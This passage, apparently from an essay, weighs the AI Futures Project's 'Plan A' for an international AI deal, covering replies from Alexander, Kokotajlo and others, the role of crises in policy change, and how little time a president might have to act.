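Alexander recognises that readers may doubt whether politicians would be so sensible. He answers that trustworthy AI forecasters could show voters and officials which policies would work. These forecasters might help in the mid-2030s, but politicians have to make the hardest decisions in 2029 or earlier, before the forecasters have earned much trust.

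The authors can reasonably reply that 5–20% is already a low estimate and that they never called the plan likely. The AI Futures Project asks critics to compare it with other existing plans instead of "some hazy but pleasant fantasy". In his round-up, thezvi answers people who think the plan will never happen with "Not with that attitude", and tells them to start working on an alternative. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, says the broad outlines are close to what its author had predicted fairly competent governments would do, but expects the details to change in practice.

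These replies are good reasons to publish the plan and argue about it, but none of them by itself makes the deal more likely. Kokotajlo hopes people will already be discussing Plan A when a president panics about AI. Alexander makes a similar point, citing the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in a crisis and follows whichever plausible plans are ready.

*AI 2027* gives some support for this, since its President deals with the crisis by using the plan his officials had worked out in most detail. But a panicking president would need more than a plan on paper. The monitoring technology would still be a year or two away if nobody had started on it. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that he expected AI research to be fully automated by about the end of 2028, and his forecasts have shortened since. The deal could still begin with a short shutdown, but only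 if China agrees at once. Otherwise the president will have to choose among B, C and D, with about as much time as the Oversight Committee had.
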